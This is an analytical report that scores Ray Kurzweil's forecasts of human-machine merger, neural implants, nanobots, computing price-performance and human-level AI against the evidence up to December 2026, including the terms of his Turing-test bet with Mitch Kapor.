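# Kurzweil's human-machine merger forecasts compared with progress in AI and brain-computer interfaces

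## What Kurzweil forecast and for when

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and futurist who forecasts that humans will merge with machines in the first half of this century. His publisher credits him with the first CCD flatbed scanner, software that recognises print in any typeface, and a machine that reads books aloud to blind people. He received the US National Medal of Technology for 1999, according to a biographical note in Edge's *The Singularity*, and later became a director of engineering at Google.

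Kurzweil forecasts a literal merger, in which devices will connect human brains to machine intelligence, people will think partly with the machine, and the machine will eventually do most of the thinking. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) called the resulting transformation the Singularity, a period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it irreversibly alters human life. He dated it to 2045 and expected three technologies to bring it about: AI built from an understanding of the brain, neural implants that would first connect the brain to machine intelligence, and tiny robots in the bloodstream that would extend the connection to the whole brain. He restated the forecast in 2024 in *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

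A neural implant is a device that surgeons place in or on the nervous system, or thread into position through a blood vessel. Examples include cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve, and deep brain stimulators, which ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. A brain-computer interface (BCI) links the brain to a computer, either reading from the brain by recording neural activity or writing to it by stimulating neurons. Nanobot is Kurzweil's word for a robot the size of a blood cell or smaller that works inside the body. Brain-derived AI uses methods that come from reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out how its circuits compute and copying the method. A large language model, by contrast, is a neural network that engineers train first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. These models power today's chatbots and AI agents, and they came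 into wide use only after 2017.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil arrived at his dates by extrapolating trends in information technology. He holds that information technologies improve exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each period, because people use each generation of tools to build the next. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. He follows price-performance most closely, meaning the amount of computation per second that a fixed sum of money buys. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he compared a mobile phone with the IBM 7094 that he and his fellow students shared at MIT. The phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, so it provided a billion times more computation per dollar.

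If price-performance doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in ten years (2^10 = 1,024), a millionfold in twenty and a billionfold in thirty. The early doublings are easy to overlook. In an example from the 2005 book, lily pads that cover just under 1% of a lake are about seven doublings away from covering all of it. Kurzweil also argues that the doubling time itself shrinks, because a technology that gets cheaper attracts more money for research. In *The Web Within Us*, an essay for a business magazine, Kurzweil (1999) put the doubling time for computer speed per unit of cost at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by the late 1990s.

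Kurzweil expects the overall curve to last, though no single technology can sustain it. On the question-and-answer page for the 2005 book, he compares technology to a gas, whose overall behaviour is predictable even though the path of any one molecule is not. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes as far as they could, then turned to transistors. By his count, Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors on a flat chip, was the fifth such paradigm. In 2005 he gave it about fifteen more years and expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to take over.

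Getting from chips to brains and nanobots takes a further claim. Kurzweil applies the law to brain scanning, whose resolution he thought was doubling each year, and to genetics, where the cost of reading one base pair of DNA had fallen from ten dollars in 1990 to about a penny. He then argues that everything of value will eventually become information technology, manufactured goods included. The forecasts about implants and nanobots lean heavily on this, and it seems to me*—*

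though Kurzweil would disagree—the weakest step in the argument. Price-performance is an aggregate over thousands of chips and firms, like the gas. A nanobot that works in a capillary, or an implant that healthy people want, is closer to the single molecule, and Kurzweil accepts that nobody can predict particular projects.

The date of 2045 comes from the same kind of arithmetic. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction by a research group that studies the future of AI, sets out the steps:

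- In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10^17 calculations per second.
- The world spends about $10^12 a year on computing, enough for a billion such purchases, so each year's new hardware adds about 10^26 calculations per second. That is Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together.
- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone buys 10^26. A year's new hardware then has a billion times the capacity of all those brains, which Kurzweil considers a profound enough change to call the Singularity.

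Going from 10^17 to 10^26 takes thirty doublings in about fifteen years, or one every six months. Doubling every year would be too slow, so the date also depends on the doubling time continuing to shrink. AI Impacts also objects that Kurzweil gives no clear reason why a billionfold is the threshold. He argues that software will improve fast but does not estimate its progress in years, so the calculation does not guarantee that software will be ready when the hardware is.

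### The forecasts and their wording

Kurzweil's first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), ended with a forecast that machine intelligence would become indistinguishable from human intelligence before 2050. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) was far more specific, with whole chapters describing 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in the present tense. In his forecast for 2019, people talk and gesture to computers in their walls and clothing, and some have begun relationships with automated companions. Paraplegics walk with the help of nerve stimulation and robotic exoskeletons. Engineers have started to use findings from brain scans in artificial neural networks. By 2029, implants are becoming available for memory and reasoning as well as for sight and hearing, and most people accept machines' claims to be conscious.

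The best-known forecast about implants is in a reporter's words. In March 1999 The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* reported that most people would have neural implants in the 2020s to improve their senses, memory, thinking and creativity. In an essay that year, Kurzweil wrote only that implants would no longer be just for people with disabilities. The book's summary of 2029 describes them as "becoming available", a much weaker claim than that most people would have them.

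Kurzweil also worded his forecast of human-level AI in several ways. In the 2005 book, the marker is the Turing test, in which a human judge questions a machine and a person by text and tries to tell which is which. The question-and-answer page forecasts the hardware and software "to recreate human intelligence" by the end of the 2020s. In *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, O'Keefe (2013) asked Kurzweil how long a functioning artificial brain would take, and he answered that he had "consistently said 2029". These wordings don't all describe the same achievement, since a machine could pass for human in conversation without recreating a brain.

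From 2014 onwards, Kurzweil described the last step more concretely, saying that nanobots would enter the brain in the 2030s and connect the neocortex, the outer layer that handles perception, language and planning, to computers in the cloud. The Irish Times' *Nanobots will live in our brains in the 2030s, says Google boss* reported the 2017 version of this forecast, along with an 86% accuracy figure for his earlier predictions that comes from his own scoring.

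| Date | Forecast | Source | Component | Due by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A $4,000 computer is "approximately equal to the computational capability of the human brain" | Kurzweil, 1999 book | Price of computing | Yes |
| 2019 | "Significant progress" in reverse-engineering the brain from scans | Kurzweil, 1999 book | Brain-derived AI | Yes |
| 2019 | Retinal implants "have emerged but have limitations"; hearing implants are "widely used" | Kurzweil, 1999 book | Neural implants | Yes |
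| 2019 | Microscopic machines that move themselves "are beginning to be applied to commercial applications" | Kurzweil, 1999 book | Nanotechnology | Yes |
| 2020 | 10^16 calculations per second "for around $1,000" | Kurzweil, 2005 questions and answers | Price of computing | Yes |
| 2020–2025 | The resolution, speed and bandwidth "to scan the entire human brain" | The Christian Science Monitor, paraphrase | Brain scanning | Yes |
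| Mid-2020s | "effective models for all of the brain" | Kurzweil, 2005 questions and answers | Brain-derived AI | Yes |
| 2020s | "most people will have neural implants" | The Christian Science Monitor, paraphrase | Neural implants | No |
| 2020s | Implants "will not be just for people with disabilities" | Kurzweil, 1999 essay | Neural implants | No |
| 2020s | Nanotechnology "will achieve maturity" | Kurzweil, 2005 questions and answers | Nanotechnology | No |
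| End of the 2020s | "we can expect computers to pass the Turing test" | Kurzweil, 2005 book | Human-level AI | No |
| 2029 | "Direct neural pathways have been perfected for high-bandwidth connection to the human brain" | Kurzweil, 1999 book | BCIs | No |
| 2029 | The ability to scan a person's brain and "record every salient detail" | The Christian Science Monitor, quoting Kurzweil | Brain scanning | No |
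| 2030 | "nanobot technology will be feasible" | Kurzweil, 1999 essay | Nanobots | No |
| 2030s | "the nonbiological portion of our intelligence will predominate" | Kurzweil, 2005 questions and answers | Merger | No |
| 2030s | Nanobots "will connect our neocortex to the cloud" | The Irish Times, quoting Kurzweil | Nanobots and merger | No |
| 2045 | "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability" | Kurzweil, 2005 questions and answers | The Singularity | No |

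The $4,000 in the first row is in 1999 dollars and comes from the body of the 2019 chapter; the summary in the book's table of contents gives $1,000. Kurzweil also lowered his estimate of the brain's computing capacity from 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in 1999 to 10^16 in 2005, and noted that some estimates were a hundred times lower. If price-performance doubles annually, these differences shift the forecast by at most a few years, since a factor of four is two doublings, or two years.

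Kurzweil's date for the merger itself moved more. In 1999 he wrote of a "strong trend" toward merger in his chapter on 2099, and in his essay he predicted that any clear distinction between human and machine intelligence would end in the second half of the 21st century. By 2005 he expected machine thinking to predominate in the 2030s and the distinction to be gone after 2045.

### How the steps depend on one another

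Kurzweil's chain of forecasts begins with reverse-engineering the brain. He regards cheap computing as necessary but not sufficient for human-level AI, which also needs software, and he expected the software to come from this work. Better scanners would show how each region works, researchers would turn the data into working models, and the models would give AI engineers new techniques. In 2005 he counted models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and he expected a detailed understanding of all of them within two decades.

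Human-level AI could then do engineering faster than people can, because it would combine human pattern recognition with a computer's speed, exact memory and ability to share what it learns. It could also redesign itself. Nanotechnology would let engineers build at the scale of molecules, and together with AI it would produce billions of nanobots.

In the 1999 essay, Kurzweil wrote that the nanobots in the brain's capillaries would create virtual reality by replacing signals from the real senses with signals from a simulated world. When the brain sent a command to move a limb, they would intercept it and move a virtual limb instead. They would also add to the brain's own memory and processing capacity, which he regarded as fixed at a hundred trillion connections. He argued that machine intelligence, once established in the brain, would catch up through repeated doubling. A machine part with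 a millionth of the brain's capacity would match it after twenty yearly doublings.

That arithmetic depends on the link improving along with the computer. Doubling a chip's power adds little to a person's thinking if the connection between chip and neurons carries no more than it did the year before. This is clearer in the cloud version, where nearly all the computing stays outside the skull and the connection is the part that has to go inside. Kurzweil compared this version to a smartphone, which multiplies its power by calling on distant servers, but the brain has no built-in equivalent of the phone's radio.

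The 1999 essay describes scanning the brain from the inside with nanobots as the most viable way to learn how it works, but dates the nanobots to 2030, too late to help build an AI due in 2029. The 2005 timetable avoids this problem by placing effective models of the whole brain in the mid-2020s, before nanobots fill the capillaries.

Some of Kurzweil's forecasts also depend more strictly than others on earlier ones. AI could reach human level with little help from brain scans, so his date might hold even if his reasoning for it failed. The merger has fewer alternative routes. Without nanobots, it would have to rely on implants and on the high-bandwidth neural connections that Kurzweil expected by 2029.

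In this timeline, implants begin to spread among healthy people in the decade before human-level AI arrives, and nanobots follow a few years after it. Kurzweil therefore never treats AI as something that will stay separate from humans for long. "It is not an alien invasion of AI from Mars," he said in the interview that The Irish Times reported; people would make themselves smarter by merging with it.

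### What had fallen due by December 2026

Seven of the seventeen forecasts in the table were due by December 2026: the four for 2019, the $1,000 computer for 2020, the scanning of an entire brain by 2025, and effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. "Mid-2020s" is imprecise, but it is fair to count that forecast as due because Kurzweil's 2005 book allowed two decades for understanding every brain region, and that period ended in 2025.

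The three entries for the 2020s as a whole are harder to date. A strict reader could say that the forecast of most people having implants in the 2020s requires most people to have them for a good part of the decade. A more generous reader would give Kurzweil until the end of 2029, which is also the deadline for human-level AI, perfected neural connections and the recording of a person's brain in every salient detail.

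Kurzweil forecast that nanobots would be feasible by 2030, and neither that deadline nor those for his 2030s and 2045 forecasts have passed. For now, the evidence on these forecasts is indirect and comes mostly from the steps he expected to come first: brain scans, brain models and the first implants for healthy people.

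## How earlier assessors scored Kurzweil, and the rules used here

Several people have scored Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts for 2009 and 2019, with results ranging from 7% to 94% correct. They disagreed more about what his forecasts meant than about what had happened. Anyone scoring the seven merger forecasts now due first has to decide what each one means.

### Kurzweil's score for himself

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil scored the 147 forecasts he counted for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups add up to 127, or 86%. The Irish Times repeated this figure without mentioning who did the marking. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) names Kurzweil as the source and adds that some independent estimates are much lower.

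Kurzweil calls a forecast "essentially correct" if it was still false at the end of 2009 but likely to come true within a year or two. For instance, he had forecast that supercomputers would match the brain's capacity, which he then put at 20 petaflops (2 × 10^16 calculations per second). The fastest machine of 2010 reached about an eighth of that. IBM was building Sequoia, a 20-petaflop machine it expected to start up in 2012, and Kurzweil counted the forecast as essentially correct.

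Kurzweil defends the "essentially correct" category with a story about a bet. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In a film Kurzweil made, an AI called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033, so Kapor wins the money. Kurzweil argues that his vision of the future would still be the essentially correct one, because critics like Kapor think he is wrong by centuries.

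This defence has some merit. If what Kurzweil forecast for 2029 happened in 2033, a critic who had expected it to take centuries would have been further off than he was, but his forecast would still be false. Kurzweil also cares about dates more than this defence implies, since he says he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing. The science journalist John Rennie used that remark against him in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), arguing that a company that had planned its products around Kurzweil's dates for self-driving cars or speech translation could have been in serious trouble.

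Kurzweil also complains that critics are selective about which forecasts they count. He describes a commentator who listed three of his accurate forecasts and five supposedly false ones and left out nearly all the rest. This complaint is fair, and the remedy is to score every forecast. His other complaint is that critics hold him to a single year when the 1999 book dated its forecasts by decade. Allowing for this is harder, because he doesn't say where each decade ends.

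Kurzweil interpreted the wording of his forecasts at least as generously as their dates. He had predicted computers in clothing and jewellery, and his evidence that this had come true includes a line of jackets and trousers with up to 24 pockets for gadgets. He marked "three-dimensional chips are commonly used" as correct, citing stacked image sensors and similar parts. Rennie called such chips a niche product and cited a market survey's forecast that they would make up only about 6% of the semiconductor market outside memory by 2015.

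Three of the 2009 forecasts concern the technologies of the merger:

- Kurzweil forecast "walking machines" that would let paraplegic people walk and climb stairs. He marked this correct, citing a stair-climbing wheelchair and two robotic exoskeletons, one of them unveiled in October 2010. He conceded that the wheelchair was not in widespread use.
- He forecast that engineers would have demonstrated autonomous machines, built atom by atom, with their own computational controls. He marked this partially correct. His evidence was that researchers could position single atoms and that chips had features of about 30 nanometres, and he named no autonomous machine.
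- He forecast that research on reverse-engineering the brain would have been "initiated", and marked this correct. It would have been difficult to get wrong.

### Scores by other people

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, ran a much more systematic test. He divided the 2009 forecasts into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on Reddit and on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Eighteen people volunteered, and nine of them submitted assessments. Each received the full list in a random order and graded the statements in that order, which addresses Kurzweil's complaint about selection. The possible grades were true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false.

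Armstrong published the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). They allowed Kurzweil's predictions two extra years, until 2011, to come true. Assessors were to ask whether someone who believed a statement in 1999 could have profited from it. They were not to give vague wording the benefit of the doubt or mark statements down for being obvious.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, reported 531 assessments of Kurzweil's predictions: 27% true, 15% weakly true, 11% undecided, 14% weakly false and 32% false. They considered the 42% rated true or weakly true impressive, given how specific many of the predictions were. They were much less impressed by Kurzweil's assessment of his own predictions, which suggested to them that he makes poor use of feedback. They advised giving more weight to his model of exponential trends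 in computing than to his personal judgement.

A second group, on a volunteering site called Youtopia, judged nearly the same list and found 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. These volunteers chose which statements to judge, so their result is less reliable.

Armstrong (2020), in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019*, then repeated the exercise for the book's next chapter, using 105 statements and 34 assessors. Of these assessors, 24 judged every statement, and the group made 3,078 assessments in total. Slashdot, a technology news site, gave the breakdown as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false (the rounded figures add up to 101). The share judged at least weakly true fell from 42% to 24%. Some of the drop may be due to the rules, which had assessors judge the world as it was in 2019, with no grace period. Two more years would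 not have made the least accurate predictions come true, though. All the assessors rejected five statements outright, all about virtual reality and simulated touch, including a "fully convincing" tactile environment in wide use.

The programmer Dan Luu gave the lowest score, in a 2022 essay that graded a selection of futurists. Luu started from an article by Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil. Diamandis presented the 147 forecasts as everything Kurzweil had predicted since the 1990s, but they were one book's forecasts for one year. He also linked to Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu retrieved the list as it stood when the article appeared, graded it alone, and found 7% of the predictions accurate.

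Luu's explanation is that Kurzweil "rounds up" evidence to fit an exponential curve. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year and would grow by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu put the actual growth at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

| Assessor | Forecasts scored | Correct or mostly correct | Wrong or mostly wrong |
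|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier in 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong, 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list, various dates | 7% | Not given |

These percentages don't account for how difficult the predictions were. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, largely because Caplan makes very conservative predictions and bets against other people's bad ones. Luu gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, so Kurzweil's 7% is ordinary for a futurist under Luu's grading. Armstrong suspected that most people's 1999 forecasts for 2019 would have been much worse than Kurzweil's.

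### Why the scores differ

Rennie reported the figures in the table's first row, which come from a note Kurzweil sent to a blogger who had questioned seven of his forecasts. Kurzweil counted 108 forecasts for 2009 in that note and 147 in October, and Armstrong found 172 statements in the same book. They divided Kurzweil's paragraphs differently, which affects the score. One of Armstrong's volunteers cited a forecast that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. It fails as a single forecast but earns a point for the local roads if it is split in two. Splitting can also count one failure several times. The five statements on virtual reality that every assessor rejected are variations on one idea, but they make up nearly 5% of the 2019 list.

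Most of the gap between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers' must come from something other than lateness. Without the 12 "essentially correct" forecasts, his score drops from 86% to 78%, still far above the volunteers' 42%, and the volunteers were already allowing him until 2011.

Much of the disagreement over Kurzweil's scores probably comes from words like "common", "available" and "routinely". Kurzweil had forecast eyeglasses with built-in displays that project images onto the eye. When a critic marked this false, he replied that such displays existed and that he had never said they would be common. He had used the word "commonly" in his forecast about translating telephones, and he defended that one by pointing to phone apps released in the second half of 2009. A reader in 1999 would surely have expected "commonly" to mean more than a few new apps. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*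 thought Kurzweil calls anything on sale "common", whatever its price and however few people buy it.

Scores also depend on who judges. Kurzweil has a reputation at stake when he grades himself, and for some forecasts about reading aids his evidence was a product from a company he had founded. Another commenter suggested that volunteers might not know how far the newest technology had spread, and would mark true statements as false. The two groups of volunteers had almost the same instructions but differed by 11 percentage points in the share of statements they marked false, so a difference of that size between two scores is weak evidence about Kurzweil's accuracy.

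### Software compared with hardware and biology

Kurzweil's overall accuracy rate is of limited use for judging his merger forecasts, because they depend on particular technologies. If he were reliable about software but unreliable about implants and nanobots, an average would hide the difference.

The statements that Armstrong discusses individually do not settle this, because none of them concerns implants or nanotechnology. The assessors rated the statement that the human underclass would still be an issue closest to true, with a mean of 1.3 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). The one statement about the brain was that scientists now "fully recognized" it as comprising many specialised regions, each with its own wiring. More than 46% of assessors could not decide on it, and readers objected that neuroscientists had known this long before 1999.

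In an informal assessment, a commenter who had graded the earlier forecasts thought that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software, and that this was even truer of the forecasts for 2019. Carbon nanotube chips were still nowhere near ready, while speech recognition, live captions and machine translation had become good enough within the previous few years. The blog post *How Futurists Got The Future All Wrong* is harsher. It marks as wrong Kurzweil's forecast that by 2019 people would talk to computers as they would to a human assistant, but notes that ChatGPT, released in late 2022, came close to natural conversation.

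Kurzweil's own marking shows no such pattern. Several of the forecasts for 2009 that he marked "partially correct" are about software, including synthetic voices that sound fully human and speech-to-text machines that deaf people commonly use. The difference is plausible, but it is based on one reader's impression and a few examples.

Kurzweil's errors seem to lean toward optimism. In *Reality vs. Kurzweil's expectations*, the economist Arnold Kling reread the 1999 book twenty years later. He could think of few things that had arrived sooner or turned out better than Kurzweil forecast, and many that had come later or turned out worse. Random errors would be more evenly split. Armstrong suggests scoring the 2019 statements again in 2029, in case Kurzweil was a decade early, and in 2039, in case change takes twice as long as he expected. One reader gave the first explanation a 15% chance and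 the second 25%. If the second is right, Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts for 2029 would come true around 2059.

### One implant forecast under three rules

One of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 is that retinal implants "have emerged but have limitations". A retinal implant stimulates cells at the back of a blind person's eye. BrightFocus, a charity that funds research on eye disease, describes two. Second Sight sold Argus II, whose users saw at low resolution, and discontinued it in 2019. The other, PRIMA, was in a European trial with five volunteers, and the first American patient received one in 2020.

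A strict judge might require a device that patients could get outside a trial at the end of 2019. By that standard the forecast missed, because Argus II was no longer available and PRIMA was still experimental.

A lenient judge would accept any working device. Five people with PRIMA implants are enough, and the forecast was met.

A judge who follows Kurzweil's point about decades could keep the strict requirement but extend the deadline to the end of 2028, just before the period covered by the book's next chapter. The forecast would then still be open, and PRIMA or a successor could fulfill it.

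The same facts give three different results. They also show a problem with waiting for late forecasts to come true. Armstrong remarks that many of Kurzweil's forecasts look like they will stay true once they come true, but a forecast about an implant can become false again if the company withdraws it.

I think the fairest reading of "have emerged" is that something has happened by a certain date. People had received Argus II as a commercial product by 2019, though it had obvious limitations. On that reading, this modest forecast was met.

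### The five verdicts

A useful verdict has to address separately whether the claim is true as worded, whether it came true on time, and how many people use the technology, because a single percentage combines these questions.

| Verdict | Wording | Date | Scale of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | The whole claim is true in its ordinary sense | By the end of the year or period named | At least what the wording implies |
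| Met by another route | The outcome is true, but it came from a different technology from the one Kurzweil expected | As for "met" | As for "met" |
| Partly met | A substantial part of the claim is true | On time, or the whole claim up to two years late | May be clearly smaller than the wording implies, but with real users outside trials |
| Missed | No substantial part of the claim is true, or it came true too late | The deadline has passed | Includes prototypes where Kurzweil forecast regular use |
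| Not yet due | Any | The deadline falls after December 2026 | Not scored, though early evidence may count for or against it |

This report uses the rating "met by another route" because Kurzweil forecast methods, such as learning from brain scans, as well as results. If engineers reach the result by a different method, he deserves credit for the result, but his account of how the technologies depend on one another loses some support.

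The two-year grace period comes from Armstrong. A forecast that comes true within it gets only partial credit here, because the order in which the technologies arrive matters to the merger. A forecast due by the end of 2025 that is still false in December 2026 counts as missed for now, but could change to partly met if it comes true before the end of 2027. The deadline for a forecast about a whole decade is the decade's last day.

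Kurzweil's own text takes precedence over a reporter's paraphrase, which matters most for the claim that most people would have neural implants in the 2020s. If a sentence makes two claims that could come true separately, each claim gets its own verdict.

How widely a technology must be used for a forecast to count as correct depends on the forecast's wording and on whom the technology is for. "Demonstrated" or "feasible" requires only a working example, and "available" requires a product that people can get outside a trial. "Widely used" requires regular use by a good share of the people the technology could help, and "most people" requires more than half of everybody. The NIDCD, the US government's institute for research on deafness, counts about 736,900 cochlear implants worldwide by December 2019. That count is relevant to a forecast that hearing implants would be widely used by people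 with severe hearing loss. But it amounts to roughly one device for every 10,000 people on Earth, so even a successful medical implant can be far from reaching "most people".

A verdict of "missed" should also say whether the forecast was too early or too late. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *predictions scorecard*, uses one colour for his own forecasts that prove too optimistic and another for those that prove too pessimistic. A forecaster whose dates are always too early can correct for this by choosing later ones, but that would not help with a technology that is no closer than when the forecast was made.

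## Human-level AI by 2029 and the price of computing

Most of Kurzweil's other forecasts depend on two. He expected about $1,000 to buy the computing capacity of a human brain by 2020, and he expected AI to reach human level by the end of the 2020s. In 2020, $1,000 bought far less computing capacity than he forecast. The second forecast isn't due until the end of 2029, but language models have already passed ordinary versions of the Turing test. Nobody has yet held the much harder version that Kurzweil has a bet on.

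### How much computing a brain needs

In 1999, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He multiplied its hundred trillion connections by the roughly 200 transactions per second he attributed to each. He halved the estimate in 2005 and had lowered it to 10^14 by 2024.

Other estimates of the computing needed to reproduce the brain's behaviour include 10^15 and, at the high end, 10^22. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* measures communication instead of calculation. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second, the number of links in a network that a machine can follow each second. On several assumptions, the paper estimates the brain's performance at between 0.18 × 10^14 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. Supercomputers were within a factor of ten of that when AI Impacts made the estimate, though matching the brain would have cost at least $4,700 an hour.

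Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that computers would match the brain's computing capacity in 2019, so whether he was right depends on which estimate of that capacity is used. His 2005 forecast specified 10^16 calculations per second, which can be checked against the speed and price of chips without such an estimate.

### What $1,000 bought

The number still doesn't specify what counts as a calculation. Chips process short, rough numbers faster than long, precise ones. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit arithmetic, accurate to about seven digits, to compare old hardware with new. Recent chips also offer 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit formats, which AI software uses heavily. Counting these shorter formats is generous to Kurzweil but probably fair, since a connection between two neurons is unlikely to be accurate to seven digits.

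The table takes the launch prices and peak speeds of Nvidia's top consumer graphics cards from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition review*. It excludes the cost of the rest of the computer, an omission that also favours Kurzweil.

| Card | Launch | Price | 32-bit calculations per second for $1,000 | Fastest format listed, for $1,000 | Times short of 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
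| RTX 2080 Ti | September 2018 | $1,199 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 9.0 × 10^13 (16-bit) | 110 to 900 |
| RTX 3090 | September 2020 | $1,499 | 2.4 × 10^13 | 1.9 × 10^14 (16-bit) | 53 to 420 |
| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | $1,599 | 5.2 × 10^13 | 8.3 × 10^14 (8-bit) | 12 to 190 |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | $1,999 | 5.2 × 10^13 | 1.7 × 10^15 (4-bit) | 6 to 190 |

The forecast of 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 by 2020 was therefore wrong, even with the two-year grace period. Treating the $1,000 as 2005 dollars would raise the budget by about a third, far too little to close the gap. Even in early 2025, the best value among the four new graphics cards in PC Gamer's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090* was the $749 RTX 5070 Ti, which performed 1.9 × 10^15 four-bit operations per second per $1,000, about a fifth of the target.

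Some of the progress in the table comes only from using shorter numbers. Speed per dollar in the fastest format listed doubled between the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090, but that format went from eight bits to four. In 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, speed per dollar rose by just over 1% in more than two years, before adjusting for inflation. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) criticises "Huang's law", a popular claim about how fast Nvidia's chips improve, for mixing formats from 16 bits down to 4. This nearly doubles the estimate of progress, and chipmakers can't keep shortening numbers for long.

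Kurzweil's 1999 forecast allowed a larger budget of $4,000, or roughly $6,000 in 2019 dollars. In 2019 that was enough for five RTX 2080 Ti cards, which together could do 5.4 × 10^14 calculations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or one 37th of the 2 × 10^16 he attributed to the brain in 1999. By early 2025 the same sum, adjusted again for inflation, could buy ten RTX 5070 Ti cards, which reached about 70% of the target in four-bit arithmetic, so the forecast was at least five years too early.

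Kurzweil's forecast missed, judged by the figure he gave for the brain in 1999. The five cards of 2019 do exceed his current estimate of 10^14 calculations per second, which partly supports him because the forecast was about brains. But he was using the law of accelerating returns to predict the price of hardware, and revising his estimate of the brain doesn't make that prediction more accurate.

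### How fast the price fell

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the power of information technology was doubling "about every year". In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he reports, using data through 2023, that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. That is about 13.5 doublings in 18 years, or one every 1.3 years, matching the sixteen months he gives elsewhere in the book. Doubling every year would have multiplied computing power per dollar by about 262,000, about 23 times the increase he reports.

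His figure is also high compared with other measurements, perhaps because he plots the best price-performance anyone achieved at each date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, follows many chips instead. It found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years for graphics chips, or every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. At those rates, price-performance would improve about 160-fold and 410-fold over 18 years.

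The newest AI chips have improved somewhat faster. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on them bought 49% more performance each year between 2023 and 2025, a doubling every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, so using shorter numbers doesn't by itself raise a chip's score. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought 1.4 × 10^15 bit-operations per second. Even if each bit-operation counted as a full calculation, that would be a seventh of what Kurzweil expected for 2020.

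Kurzweil's prediction that the price-performance of computing would keep growing exponentially is met, but his prediction that it would double every year is missed. It doubled every sixteen months, so it fell further behind his forecast over time.

The doubling time also matters for the 2045 forecast, which relies on thirty doublings in about fifteen years. At the recent rate of one every sixteen months, they would take forty years. The doubling time would have to get much shorter, and there is little sign of that. *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, The New Republic's review of the 2024 book, puts long-run growth at 20 quadrillion-fold over 80 years, or one doubling every eighteen months, which is only slightly slower than the recent rate.

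A forecast for 2030 looks unlikely to come true for the same reason. Kurzweil expected $1,000 of computing to be about a thousand times more powerful than a human brain by then, or 10^19 calculations per second on his 2005 estimate. Reaching that would require a 5,000-fold improvement on the best card of early 2025 in at most six years.

AI developers made up for expensive hardware by buying much more of it. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose sixteenfold, from about $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, while performance per dollar rose only two and a half times. Kurzweil had argued that cheaper technology attracts more money, but his forecasts of what $1,000 would buy don't measure what a company can do with billions. Human-level AI could therefore arrive when he predicted even though computing prices have fallen more slowly than he forecast.

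### The bet with Mitch Kapor

Kurzweil defines human-level AI as a machine that can pass a "valid" Turing test, which he thinks requires a human command of language and common sense. He expects such a machine to be far better than the best people in most fields by the time it can pass, so it would have to hide some of its ability. If it solved any mathematical problem instantly, for example, the judges would know it was a machine.

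Kurzweil (2002) gives his most exact definition in *A wager on the Turing test*, which sets out the terms of his bet with Kapor. A committee of three chooses three judges and three human "foils", people who compete with the computer to seem human. Kurzweil and Kapor each join the committee or name someone to take their place, and those two members choose the third. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation. Each judge interviews the computer and each foil by text for two hours, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The foils and the computer may lie about themselves.

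The computer then has to pass two tests:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- The judges also rank the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three foils.

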